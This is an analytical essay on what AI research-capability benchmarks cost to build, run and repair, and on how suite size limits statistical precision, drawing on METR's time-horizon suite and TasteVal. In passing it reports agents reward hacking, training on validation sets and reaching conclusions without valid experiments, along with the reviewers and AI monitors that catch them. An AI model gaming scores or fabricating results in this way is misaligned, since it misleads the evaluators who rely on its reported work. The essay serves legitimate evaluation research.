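| PaperBench | 24 GB | 12 hours | about $466 |
| RE-Bench | 640 GB | 8 to 32 hours | about $123 |
| TasteVal | 80 GB | 40 processor hours, within 120 clock hours | $282 (Opus 5.5) |

The costs come from different models and don't all cover the same things, so they are only a rough guide. RE-Bench's 640 GB is the combined memory of eight H100s. Giving every TasteVal run eight processors for the same time would raise the maximum cost from $96,000 to $768,000.

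Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that research on one H100 is far smaller in scale than research at the leading AI companies. A researcher there has to judge whether an improvement in a small model will carry over to a much larger one, and nobody can test that judgment in 40 hours on one processor. With a single processor, the agent also runs one experiment at a time, so it can learn from each result before planning the next. With a large cluster, it would have to choose a whole batch of experiments before seeing any results.

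### How fees grow with the length of a run

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of running 15 models on 77 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate analysis program or speeding up a database. Running every task once costs from about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 to $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. The total for all 15 models is about $56,000, more than half of it for GPT-6 Astra. Running every task six times with that model would cost around $183,000. These estimates use list prices without caching discounts, so the actual bills may be much lower.

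*ResearchGym* is among the cheaper examples. Its main experiment had 15 runs at $10 to $20 each in model fees, for a total of up to $300. The runs used at most 360 hours of processor time, which would cost up to $360 if a small graphics processor rents for $1 an hour. A budget based on a cheap model can be far too small for a later, more expensive one, even if the tasks stay the same.

Longer runs also cost more per hour. A language model doesn't remember earlier steps, so the scaffold has to send it the history again each time. If every step adds k tokens, the total input over n steps is:

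k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2 ≈ k × n² / 2

Input grows roughly with the square of a run's length, so a run three times as long needs about nine times as much. At that rate, the first, second and third hours of a three-hour run would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of its cost. Li and colleagues found a more even split of 18%, 31% and 51%, probably partly because successful runs stop early and cost nothing in the later hours. Caching and summaries of old steps can also slow the growth in cost.

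Li and colleagues chose their three-hour limit to save money. A one-hour limit would have cut spending by 82%, but 42% of the successes came after the first hour. It would also have moved hy4 from fourth place to ninth in the ranking. Stopping TasteVal runs at 30 processor hours would save up to $24,000, but 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved after that point, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. A shorter limit would therefore hide some of newer models' advantage.

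Hard tasks are expensive to run because failed attempts usually use the whole time limit. In Li and colleagues' suite, 83% to 99% of the cost of running each model went on tasks it never solved. Running GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task. With pass-or-fail scoring, most of that money would go on attempts recorded only as failures. Li and colleagues give partial credit, which at least shows how far each model got.

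### Why long tasks take longer to fix

Builders also pay for trial runs before a task is ready. If a builder tests each version of a TasteVal task on three models, with two runs per model, and needs four versions to remove the faults, the 24 runs would cost about $6,800 at Opus 5.5's rate. That is nearly twice the $3,570 cost of designing and implementing the task.

The delay may be a bigger problem. All six trials of one version can run at the same time, but the builder can't correct the task until they finish. At up to five days per round, four rounds take up to 20 days, plus the time to read the transcripts. With a three-hour task, the builder could finish four rounds in two days. A team can work on several tasks while it waits, but each one still takes weeks to finish.

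Shorter trial runs would help, but they can miss faults that only appear late. When Li and colleagues extended their runs from 90 minutes to three hours, they also began scoring the agent's work every 30 minutes. Intermediate scoring can expose problems that a single final score would hide, such as files left over from an earlier check or grading data that leaks to the agent. Li and colleagues also fixed three configuration faults that had stopped some tasks from producing a score, then repeated the affected runs.

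If someone found a serious fault in a TasteVal task after the main experiment, the builders might have to redo 120 model runs, at about $34,000, and three expert runs, at about $27,000. The $6,800 for trial runs saves money on average if it lowers the chance of such a $61,000 repair by more than 11 percentage points.

### The labor in each METR evaluation

Testing a new model on a finished suite still takes staff time. METR first sets up access to the model and learns how it behaves. For an openly available model, this includes finding a provider that runs it correctly and doesn't store data, because some of METR's tasks are private. Staff then try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

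The main evaluation has six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in the current suite would be 1,368, so the figure of 1,000 may come from the earlier suite of 170 tasks. The runs take about a day in theory, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough token budget.

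METR then looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way the task doesn't allow. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. If two people worked on it full-time at $119 an hour, the labor would cost between $9,500 and $19,000 per model. METR says it has limited capacity, and in May its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

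Jaffe and Sherburn leave more of this review to an AI auditor, which can take up to 100 turns to inspect one run. They confirm every flagged submission by hand. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on the validation set. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from the best current models, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful design of the tasks and prompts. If they are right, extra hours spent closing loopholes while building the tasks also reduce review time for every later model.

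### Repairing METR's suite

Checks before release miss some problems. When METR prepared its January 2026 suite, it changed 53 of the original 170 tasks and removed 15, which together made up 40% of the original suite. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on.

| What METR did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Changed the definition | 27 |
| Changed the human time estimate | 13 |
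| Changed both | 13 |
| Removed the task | 15 |
| Left the task unchanged | 102 |
| Added a new task | 73 |

Of the 40 tasks with a new definition, a third also got a new human time. Correcting and retesting all 40 would have cost about $38,000 at $119 an hour if each took one working day, not counting any new human attempts.

METR also had to measure the models again, but did so for only 14 of the 33 it had tested on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffolds, or had never been close to the best. At six runs per task, testing 14 models would take about 19,000 runs. METR had moved to new evaluation software at the same time, so it ran several models on both systems to see how much the software affected the results.

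With METR's new set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mostly to the different tasks and random noise. The doubling time since 2023 also dropped from 165 to 131 days. An evaluator who repairs a suite without retesting old models could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in AI progress.

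### How quickly the new suite wore out

The enlarged suite, which METR released on January 29, had more than twice as many long tasks as the old one, but METR said at the time that there were relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the suite as "now nearly saturated".

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures and finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to locate that point precisely. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

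The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are few failures. METR (2026) said in March that it had corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. On May 8, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

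This was faster than the trend suggested. If time horizons double every d days, a suite that works up to a horizon of L lasts for:

useful life = d × log₂(L / current best horizon)

In January the longest time horizon was 320 minutes (5.3 hours), a third of the suite's 16-hour limit and 1.58 doublings below it. At the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023, the horizon would have reached the limit in about seven months. At the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024, it would have taken just under five. The warning came after a little over three months.

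METR published its next major update in November, more than six months after the warning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* report. In one of the added tasks, models design new AI evaluations that METR researchers score, and in another, models score philosophical arguments.

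Tasks such as judging philosophical arguments and designing evaluations may stay useful as tests for longer, since models still do worse than people at the first, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But these tasks also take up METR's staff time. When researchers have to read and score every submission, they have to repeat that work for each new model.

### Cost per month of useful life

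Since suites wear out, their total price matters less than what they cost for each month they remain useful:

cost per month = (construction + repair) / useful months + monthly running costs

Building TasteVal costs about $248,000, and running a new model on it 48 times costs about $13,500. The table assumes one new model a month and no repairs.

| Useful life | Construction per month | Running costs per month | Total per month |
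|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $82,700 | $13,500 | $96,200 |
| 12 months | $20,700 | $13,500 | $34,200 |
| 24 months | $10,300 | $13,500 | $23,800 |

Extra design work can save money if it makes the suite last longer. Spending ten more hours on each task would cost about $9,500 in total. If that extended the suite's life from 12 months to 13, it would save about $900 a month.

The human baseline runs alone for METR's original suite cost $150,000, by the figure Kwa mentioned to abstractapplic. That is about $15,000 a month over the ten months before the enlarged suite replaced the original. But METR kept 155 of the tasks, many of them unchanged, so some of the spending also benefited the new suite. Counting up to the warning in May lowers the cost to about $11,000 a month, and some of the tasks can still measure weaker models after that.

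A suite of pass-or-fail tasks needs longer tasks to stay useful for longer. If time horizons double every four months, each additional year of use requires tasks eight times as long, so a suite that works up to 16 hours would have to work up to 128. At METR's base rate of $100 an hour, one human attempt at a 128-hour task costs $12,800 before bonuses and failed attempts. A further year would raise that to about $102,000.

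A continuous score can keep a task useful after models match the best expert, without making the task longer or requiring the expert to do the 40-hour task again. On TasteVal, models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months (95% confidence interval: 8.4 to 29.8 months). If the best achievable result on a task is four times as far from the starting solution as the best expert's result, a model that matches that expert has two doublings left, which would take about 29 months on that trend.

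## How cost limits suite size and statistical power

For about $248,000 in design work and expert pay, Jaffe and Sherburn got eight tasks and a fairly imprecise estimate. The best model they tested, Opus 5.5, has a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Across that interval, the model needs between 13% and 77% less computing than the best expert to reach the same score.

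More tasks would narrow this range, but each one costs about $31,000: $3,570 for design and three expert runs at $9,123.

### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Running Opus 5.5 again on an existing task costs only $282. To see what an extra run buys, split the score of one run into three parts:

score = μ + a + e

Here μ is the model's average over all the tasks the builders might have written, a is the difference between its typical result on this task and μ, and e is the random variation in a single run. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a is the between-task variance, and that of e is the within-task variance.

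Averaging k runs on one task divides the variance of the luck by k. It does nothing to a, which is the same in every run. Averaging over T independent tasks then divides everything by T:

variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / T

With unlimited runs, the within-task term disappears, but the between-task variance divided by T remains. Only new tasks reduce it.

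Suppose the two variances are equal. Going from one run per task to six narrows the confidence interval by 24%. Going from six to infinitely many narrows it by another 7%, about as much as adding one task would in a suite of TasteVal's size.

In METR's suite, extra runs seem to add even less. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed third half the time, the between-task variance is 1/6 and the within-task variance is 1/12. Going from six runs per task to infinitely many would then narrow the interval by only 4%.

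*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI models in METR's public data. If runs were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. One of the paper's statistical models therefore gives less weight to repeated runs.

Tasks can repeat each other too. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and a model that does unusually well on one task in a family will probably do well on the others. With F families of equal size, the formula gains a term:

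variance = family variance / F + between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × k)

If half of the variation between tasks comes from differences between families of related tasks, METR's 228 tasks would be about as informative as 117 unrelated ones, ignoring random variation between runs. A builder who writes many variants of one idea to save money therefore gets more tasks but little extra precision. METR allows for this by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one.

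### Estimating the uncertainty by resampling

Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty from their results with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates building and running the suite again. METR does it in four steps:

1. Draw task families at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family.
3. Draw runs in the same way within each chosen task.
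4. Recalculate the model's time horizon.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks aren't grouped into families, so they resample tasks and then runs, 1,000 times. With eight tasks, each task is missing from about a third of the samples, so a single unusual task can make the interval much wider. They report that a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and that resampling the tasks contributes most of the uncertainty.

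A bootstrap resamples only the tasks in the suite, so it can't show how a model does on kinds of research those tasks leave out. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow with very few tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its interval comes from seven. A textbook interval for seven results extends 2.45 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, which would give a range of about 1.0 to 5.3. The model would then be barely distinguishable from the experts, if at all.

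TasteVal's interval also leaves out chance variation in the human results, because every draw uses the same ones. Other experts might have set a higher or lower standard on some tasks. Adding new tasks would reduce this problem too, since each would have its own experts.

### How many tasks TasteVal would need

The published interval allows a rough estimate of how many tasks a more precise suite would need. The illustrative calculations below assume that new tasks would vary as much as the existing ones, and that the multipliers roughly follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios.

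On that scale, the interval is ln 4.37 − ln 1.15 = 1.335 wide. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the spread between tasks divided by the square root of their number:

standard error = 1.335 / 3.92 ≈ 0.34

spread between tasks = 0.34 × √7 ≈ 0.90

If Opus 5.5 had done all eight tasks with the same interval, the spread would be 0.96. A spread of 0.90 means a task's multiplier is typically above or below the average by a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.90). The figure also includes a little luck from individual runs.

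Halving the interval's width requires four times as many completed tasks, or 28. If the model still refused one task in eight, the suite would need 32. Building the 24 extra tasks would cost about $743,000, three times as much as the first eight. It would also take 720 hours of design work and 72 more experts with directly relevant research experience, and finding those experts may be harder than finding the money. Six runs on each new task would add about $41,000 for Opus 5.5, or up to $812,000 for all 20 models if the others cost as much to run.

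A suite's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a model's true multiplier is 1.5, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude 1. The natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405, must then be at least 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

tasks needed = (2.8 × 0.90 / 0.405)² ≈ 39

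The suite would need about 44 tasks to allow for refusals. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, at a construction cost of $31,000 per completed task.

| Completed tasks | 95% interval if the estimate is 2.3 | Chance of detecting a true 1.5 | Smallest multiplier detected 80% of the time | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 to 4.5 | 22% | 2.6 | $217,000 |
| 14 | 1.4 to 3.7 | 39% | 2.0 | $434,000 |
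| 28 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 66% | 1.6 | $868,000 |
| 39 | 1.7 to 3.1 | 80% | 1.5 | $1,209,000 |
| 100 | 1.9 to 2.7 | 99% | 1.3 | $3,100,000 |

With seven tasks, TasteVal would miss a true 50% advantage over the best expert more than three times out of four. It may have missed such an advantage for both Claude Fable 5.1, which has a multiplier of 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70), and GPT-6 Astra, which has 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02). Both ranges include 1, so the results don't show whether either model beats the experts.

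Low power also makes successful detections misleading. With a standard error of 0.34, the interval excludes 1 only if the estimate is above 1.95. If a model's true multiplier is 1.5, any result that shows it beating the experts must therefore exaggerate its lead. For the same reason, Opus 5.5's true multiplier could well be lower than the estimated 2.30.

Choosing a different measure doesn't help much. Opus 5.5's final score relative to the best expert, ignoring how much computing it used, is 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31). This interval is far narrower than the one for the compute multiplier, but the differences between models are also smaller. GPT-4 gets 0.22 on this measure, compared with 0.03 on the compute multiplier. Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is about 2.0 standard errors on final scores and 2.4 on the compute multiplier.

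The extra precision may not be worth its price. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. At that rate, it rises from 1.5 to 2.6 in about 2.4 months. By spending almost $1 million to expand from seven completed tasks to 39, evaluators would mainly learn two or three months sooner that models had passed the experts. That may still be worth the money to an AI company that has to choose safeguards before its next release.

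### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

A builder with a fixed budget can buy more tasks or more runs. Let b be the cost of building one task, c the cost of one run, and M the number of models. A task then costs b + k × M × c in total, and a budget B pays for B / (b + k × M × c) tasks. Putting this number into the variance formula gives:

variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) × (b + k × M × c) / B

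When multiplied out, this has one term that grows with k, because runs take money away from tasks, and one that shrinks with k, because runs average out luck. The variance is lowest where those two terms are equal:

best k = (within-task standard deviation / between-task standard deviation) × √(b / (M × c))

Suppose a task costs $31,000, a run costs $282, and scores have the same standard deviation across runs of one task as across tasks. The best number of runs per task is then about 10 when testing one model and about 2 per model when testing 20. If the standard deviation across runs is only half that across tasks, these numbers drop to about 5 and 1.

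Jaffe and Sherburn's six runs lie between these figures. With 20 models and equal standard deviations, reaching the same precision costs about 19% more with six runs per task than with two. Some extra runs are worth paying for, because an evaluator with only one run per task can't tell bad luck from a real weakness and has no other result to use if that run breaks. But a builder who expects to test many future models should favor more tasks and fewer runs.

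With two experts per task instead of three, $248,000 would have paid for 11 tasks instead of eight, and the interval would have been about 15% narrower. But the human standard would have been weaker, so every model would have looked better.

### What METR got from a larger suite

When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. If every task were equally informative, 34% more tasks would narrow an interval by 14% on a logarithmic scale. The changes calculated from METR's figures are much less uniform.

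| Model | Time horizon in minutes, 170 tasks | Time horizon in minutes, 228 tasks | Change in interval width (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | −40% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | about 0 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | −1% |
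| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | +11% |

The likely reason is that METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. If only those tasks mattered, the formula would predict a 33% narrowing, fairly close to what happened for Opus 4.5.

A pass-or-fail task reveals the most about a model when the outcome is uncertain. For the type of curve METR uses, the information from one run is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 98%, so one task that a model solves half the time provides about as much information as 13 that it solves 98% of the time. Cheap, short tasks add to the task count, but for the best models, only long, expensive tasks narrow the confidence interval much.

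This improvement cost METR less than building new tasks would have. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, and METR had left them out of the original paper because they had not yet passed its quality checks. Further improvement would require building new long tasks. The gain was also brief, because three weeks after the release METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about as wide relative to the estimate as Opus 4.5's was on the old suite.

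Opus 4.6 also shows how much can depend on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the time horizons without that part. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, all public, and on four of them Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
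|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Training on the public tasks could have explained the jump, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects the drop is just noise from relying on so few tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternative statistical methods it tried made less difference than that.

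### Three hundred tasks, or fewer good ones

Measuring performance at higher reliability takes many more tasks. In METR's January note, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. This fits a simple calculation. If a model fails 1% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent ones in a row, so an evaluator needs roughly 300 straight successes to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

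At TasteVal's cost per task, one such range would cost $9.3 million. METR's tasks can be cheaper, but its later bounty rate was at least $300 per hour of task length, so 300 eight-hour tasks would still cost at least $720,000, not counting human baseline runs.

Money alone wouldn't be enough to measure a 99% time horizon. Kwa adds that far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and the method would put its 99% time horizon at zero. METR had to repair or remove so many of its original tasks that a fault rate well below 1% looks very hard to reach.

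Kwa says METR's first suite was small because the team put quality before quantity. A simple calculation partly supports that choice. Suppose a model's true success rate on a certain kind of task is 80%. With 30 sound tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is 7.3 percentage points. With 300 tasks of which 10% are impossible, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, but the expected score is 72%, so the typical total error is 8.4 points. The 30 sound tasks therefore give the better estimate, and adding more tasks with the same flaw rate to the larger suite would never bring its total error below 8 points.

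High-quality tasks can't make up for a lack of variety. Results from a suite of five perfect tasks would still depend heavily on which five the builders happened to choose. Kwa himself writes that the size of METR's suite was fine at first but was becoming a problem.

### Do shared errors rescue small suites?

These large numbers matter less when an evaluator compares two models or measures a trend. If a suite contains tasks that suit language models, every model's score is too high, and the error mostly cancels in the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their models' errors as highly correlated and trust the trend more than any single multiplier. Kwa makes the same point about METR's suite more cautiously, saying that error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller".

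If two models' results vary equally across T tasks, with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their average scores is:

variance of the difference = 2 × (1 − ρ) × variance of one model's average score

The standard error of the difference is the same as that of a single score when ρ = 0.5, and less than half as large when ρ = 0.9.

TasteVal provides some direct evidence on this, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the same models under different conditions. The last column of the table compares each interval's width, on a logarithmic scale, with the width it would have if the two results were unrelated.

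| Comparison | Tasks | Ratio of multipliers (95% interval) | Width compared with unrelated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 with a separate coding agent, against Opus 4.8 writing its own code | 8 | 1.05 (0.69 to 1.67) | 43% |
| Opus 5.0 with the metric hidden, against the metric shown | 4 | 0.49 (0.19 to 1.04) | 83% |
| Opus 4.5 with the metric hidden, against the metric shown | 4 | 0.40 (0.13 to 1.10) | 84% |

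For Opus 4.8, the same precision would take more than five times as many tasks if the errors were not shared. But hiding the metric changes the tasks themselves, so much less of the error cancels. By the same power calculation as before, Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed about 12 tasks, not four, for an 80% chance of confirming that hiding the metric halves Opus 5.0's multiplier.

Opus 4.8's results in its two setups are statistically indistinguishable, but the interval is consistent with the separate coding agent making the model anywhere from 31% worse to 67% better. An evaluator would need about 96 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20%. Finding no difference on a small suite is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

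Two different models' results are probably less closely correlated than one model's results in two setups. The estimated ratio between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is 1.34. Even if their results were as closely correlated as Opus 4.8's two results, at about 0.82, the interval would be roughly 0.85 to 2.1, so TasteVal doesn't reliably show which of its two highest-ranked models in the main experiment is better.

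The suite is better at measuring trends. Before December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months (6.6 to 54), and since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). The intervals don't overlap, and the speedup holds up in most of Jaffe and Sherburn's checks. Even without the two newest models, it appears in 82% of the resampled results. Eight tasks seem to be enough to show that progress sped up, but they are too few for a precise forecast. At the two ends of the newer interval, a year of growth would multiply the best models' score by about 5 or by more than 130.

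METR's change of suite is a harder test because it replaced or altered some of the tasks. If the errors were fully shared, new tasks would raise or lower every model's horizon by about the same factor. Instead, GPT-5's horizon rose and that of the 1106 version of GPT-4 fell, so the ratio between them changed more than either horizon did, from 16 to 59. The ratio changed less for models closer in ability, with Opus 4.5's horizon going from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times.

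This makes sense if the errors come from particular groups of tasks. GPT-5's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take several hours and GPT-4's on tasks that take several minutes, so adding or removing a few long tasks changes GPT-5's horizon but barely changes GPT-4's. Two models share errors mainly when the same tasks are difficult for both.

METR's long-run doubling time was 196 days with either suite, although both calculations used the old estimates for the three oldest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) with the old suite to 131 days (107 to 161) with the new one. The new figure is inside the old interval, but METR points out that this interval is for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the 20% drop is larger than it seems.

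Other checks mostly support the trend:

- *Leaving out the shortest tasks.* *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, found that growth from 2023 to 2025 without those tasks was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025.
- *Allowing for errors in human times.* ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reports that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals for single models grew 14% wider. One possible bias remains untested: if METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the doubling time itself could be wrong.
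- *Allowing a bend in the curve.* METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian find almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. With a curve that allows for this, some models' horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

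All three checks use tasks METR already had, so they can't reveal what a different selection would show.

Kwa regards the slope of the long-run trend as the important result, not the exact horizon of any one model, and METR's suite was large enough to estimate that slope. But a safety decision is usually about one new model, often the best so far, and both suites are least precise for such models. To measure one more precisely, METR needs tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and those tasks cost the most to build and to have people attempt.

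## Using AI to build tasks

If an AI system can write instructions, code and test data for a few dollars, an evaluator may not need to pay an expert $3,570 to design a task. Evaluators already use AI to assist experts who remain in charge of the task, to extract tasks from published papers and their code, and to generate whole tasks that automatic checks then accept or reject.

### Assisting an expert

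As part of TasteVal's reviews, Jaffe and Sherburn had AI systems try to break the tasks. In a task like the nine-language one, an attacking agent might try to pass off AI-written Zulu as text from the pool.

AI attacks save money if they expose faults before anyone pays for days of human work. A full run with Opus 5.5 costs $282, so it pays for itself if it saves a human expert, at $119 an hour, about 2.4 hours of testing. An attack that only reads the scoring code and tries a few submissions should cost much less.

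Jaffe and Sherburn don't estimate how many hours the AI attacks saved. Their 30 hours per task may already reflect some of those savings, so designing the same tasks without AI may have taken longer.

AI can also check a task's instructions against its scoring program. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check that each task's instructions included everything an agent needs to satisfy the grader, without giving away hidden answers. OpenAI found missing requirements in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests check for details that the problem description never mentions. A model can look for such omissions in minutes, and it may catch ones that the author, who knows what the instructions were supposed to mean, would overlook.

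### Extracting tasks from papers

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 461 tasks made from 51 papers presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2024. In each task, an agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with important files removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

The pipeline works as follows:

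1. The builders choose papers with public code, favoring those with many citations and popular code repositories.
2. Software converts each paper, including its tables and figures, into searchable text. A language model looks for the main findings, then goes through the evaluation sections one at a time and turns them into research questions. It searches the whole paper again for details it missed.
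3. An agent receives the question, the method and the expected result, and searches the authors' code for the scripts that produce that result.
4. The pipeline runs those scripts on a clean system and compares the output with the paper. If they don't match, the agent tries again.
5. The agent converts the working scripts into a list of requirements, which becomes part of the answer key.
6. A person checks the task against the paper and code, and the builders hide the files that would give away the answer.

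The result is about nine tasks per paper and 12,737 separately graded requirements, or 250 per paper. PaperBench has about 416 requirements per paper, but each of its rubrics took many tens of hours to write.

Kon and colleagues describe the final human review as lightweight because the reviewer only compares material the pipeline has already collected. If the review takes 15 minutes per task, reviewing all 461 tasks would take about 115 hours and cost $13,700 at TasteVal's rate, or $30 per task. If it takes an hour per task, the total would be about $55,000, or $119 per task. Tasks for which the agent found no matching code need a fuller manual check. Even so, the human labor per task would cost far less than designing a TasteVal task.

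*MLExpert* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns old Kaggle competitions into tasks. One agent filters the competitions by status, size and submission format, and others build, test and repair each task, giving it hidden test data and a standard scoring program. People then remove tasks with unresolved problems in the labels or scoring. Chan and colleagues did much of this work by hand for MLE-bench. However, the new pipeline makes tasks for training a model, and a few faulty tasks probably do less harm in training than in a test.

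### Public solutions

Extracting tasks from published papers is cheap because the ideas, research and code already exist, but the answers are also public.

Kon and colleagues hide the relevant files and use an AI monitor to check the agent's logs for signs that the agent opened the paper, retrieved old versions of the code or made up data. These measures can stop an agent from looking up the answer during a run, but they can't remove it from the model's training data.

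The first results suggest that public solutions didn't make the tasks easy. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, got every part of the task right in 1.4% of cases, and in 0.5% if its code also had to run. But the agents used early 2025 models and had at most 40 minutes per task. Later models may have seen the papers and code many more times in training.

Kon and colleagues also found that agents could produce plausible conclusions without running a valid experiment. A model could do this by remembering the paper or by guessing well. The researchers reduce this problem by giving credit for a conclusion only when the experimental design is also right.

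Another problem is that the answer key describes only the experiment the paper's authors chose, so the grading counts additions, such as an extra image-recognition model, as errors. Some additions are surely mistakes, but a researcher might have good reasons for others. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring the result and letting the AI system choose the method.

Extraction could still help to build original tasks from unpublished papers, since the pipeline needs only a finished paper and working code. Kirgis and colleagues got two problems in total from their two unpublished papers, while this approach might get about nine from each. Few outside evaluators have access to enough unpublished research, but an AI company has plenty of its own.

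### Generating tasks from working programs

Li and colleagues designed each of the first 46 tasks in their command-line suite individually and found this approach expensive to scale. They built 30 of the 31 tasks added in October 2026 with a pipeline that starts from a working scientific or engineering program.

Suppose the program simulates how sound travels through a room. The builders identify the settings that matter, perhaps the size of the room and the position of the microphone, and run the program under nine different combinations. They show the agent the inputs and outputs of six runs and keep the other three for grading. Without seeing the program, the agent has to work out its behavior from the six examples and write its own version, which must also give the right output for the three hidden runs. The agent can earn partial credit on a six-stage scale.

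A task must pass three checks before it enters the suite. The original program has to get a perfect score on every hidden case, the starting files have to leave real work for the agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to review the instructions.

This method makes grading very little work. Running the original program produces the answer key and proves that the task can be done, so nobody has to write a reference solution. Adding more hidden cases also takes little work.

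However, no agent can do better than a perfect copy. GPT-6 Astra already averages 0.93 out of 1 on these 30 tasks and solves 24 of them, compared with an average of 0.54 and 13 solved on the other 47. Most of the generated tasks would probably fail TasteVal's saturation criterion. Researchers also usually have no working program to copy. A builder could train a small model with a secret method and ask the agent to infer it, but this wouldn't test whether the agent can find a better method.

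### What a generated task costs

Two other pipelines report very low prices per task. Neither makes machine learning research tasks.

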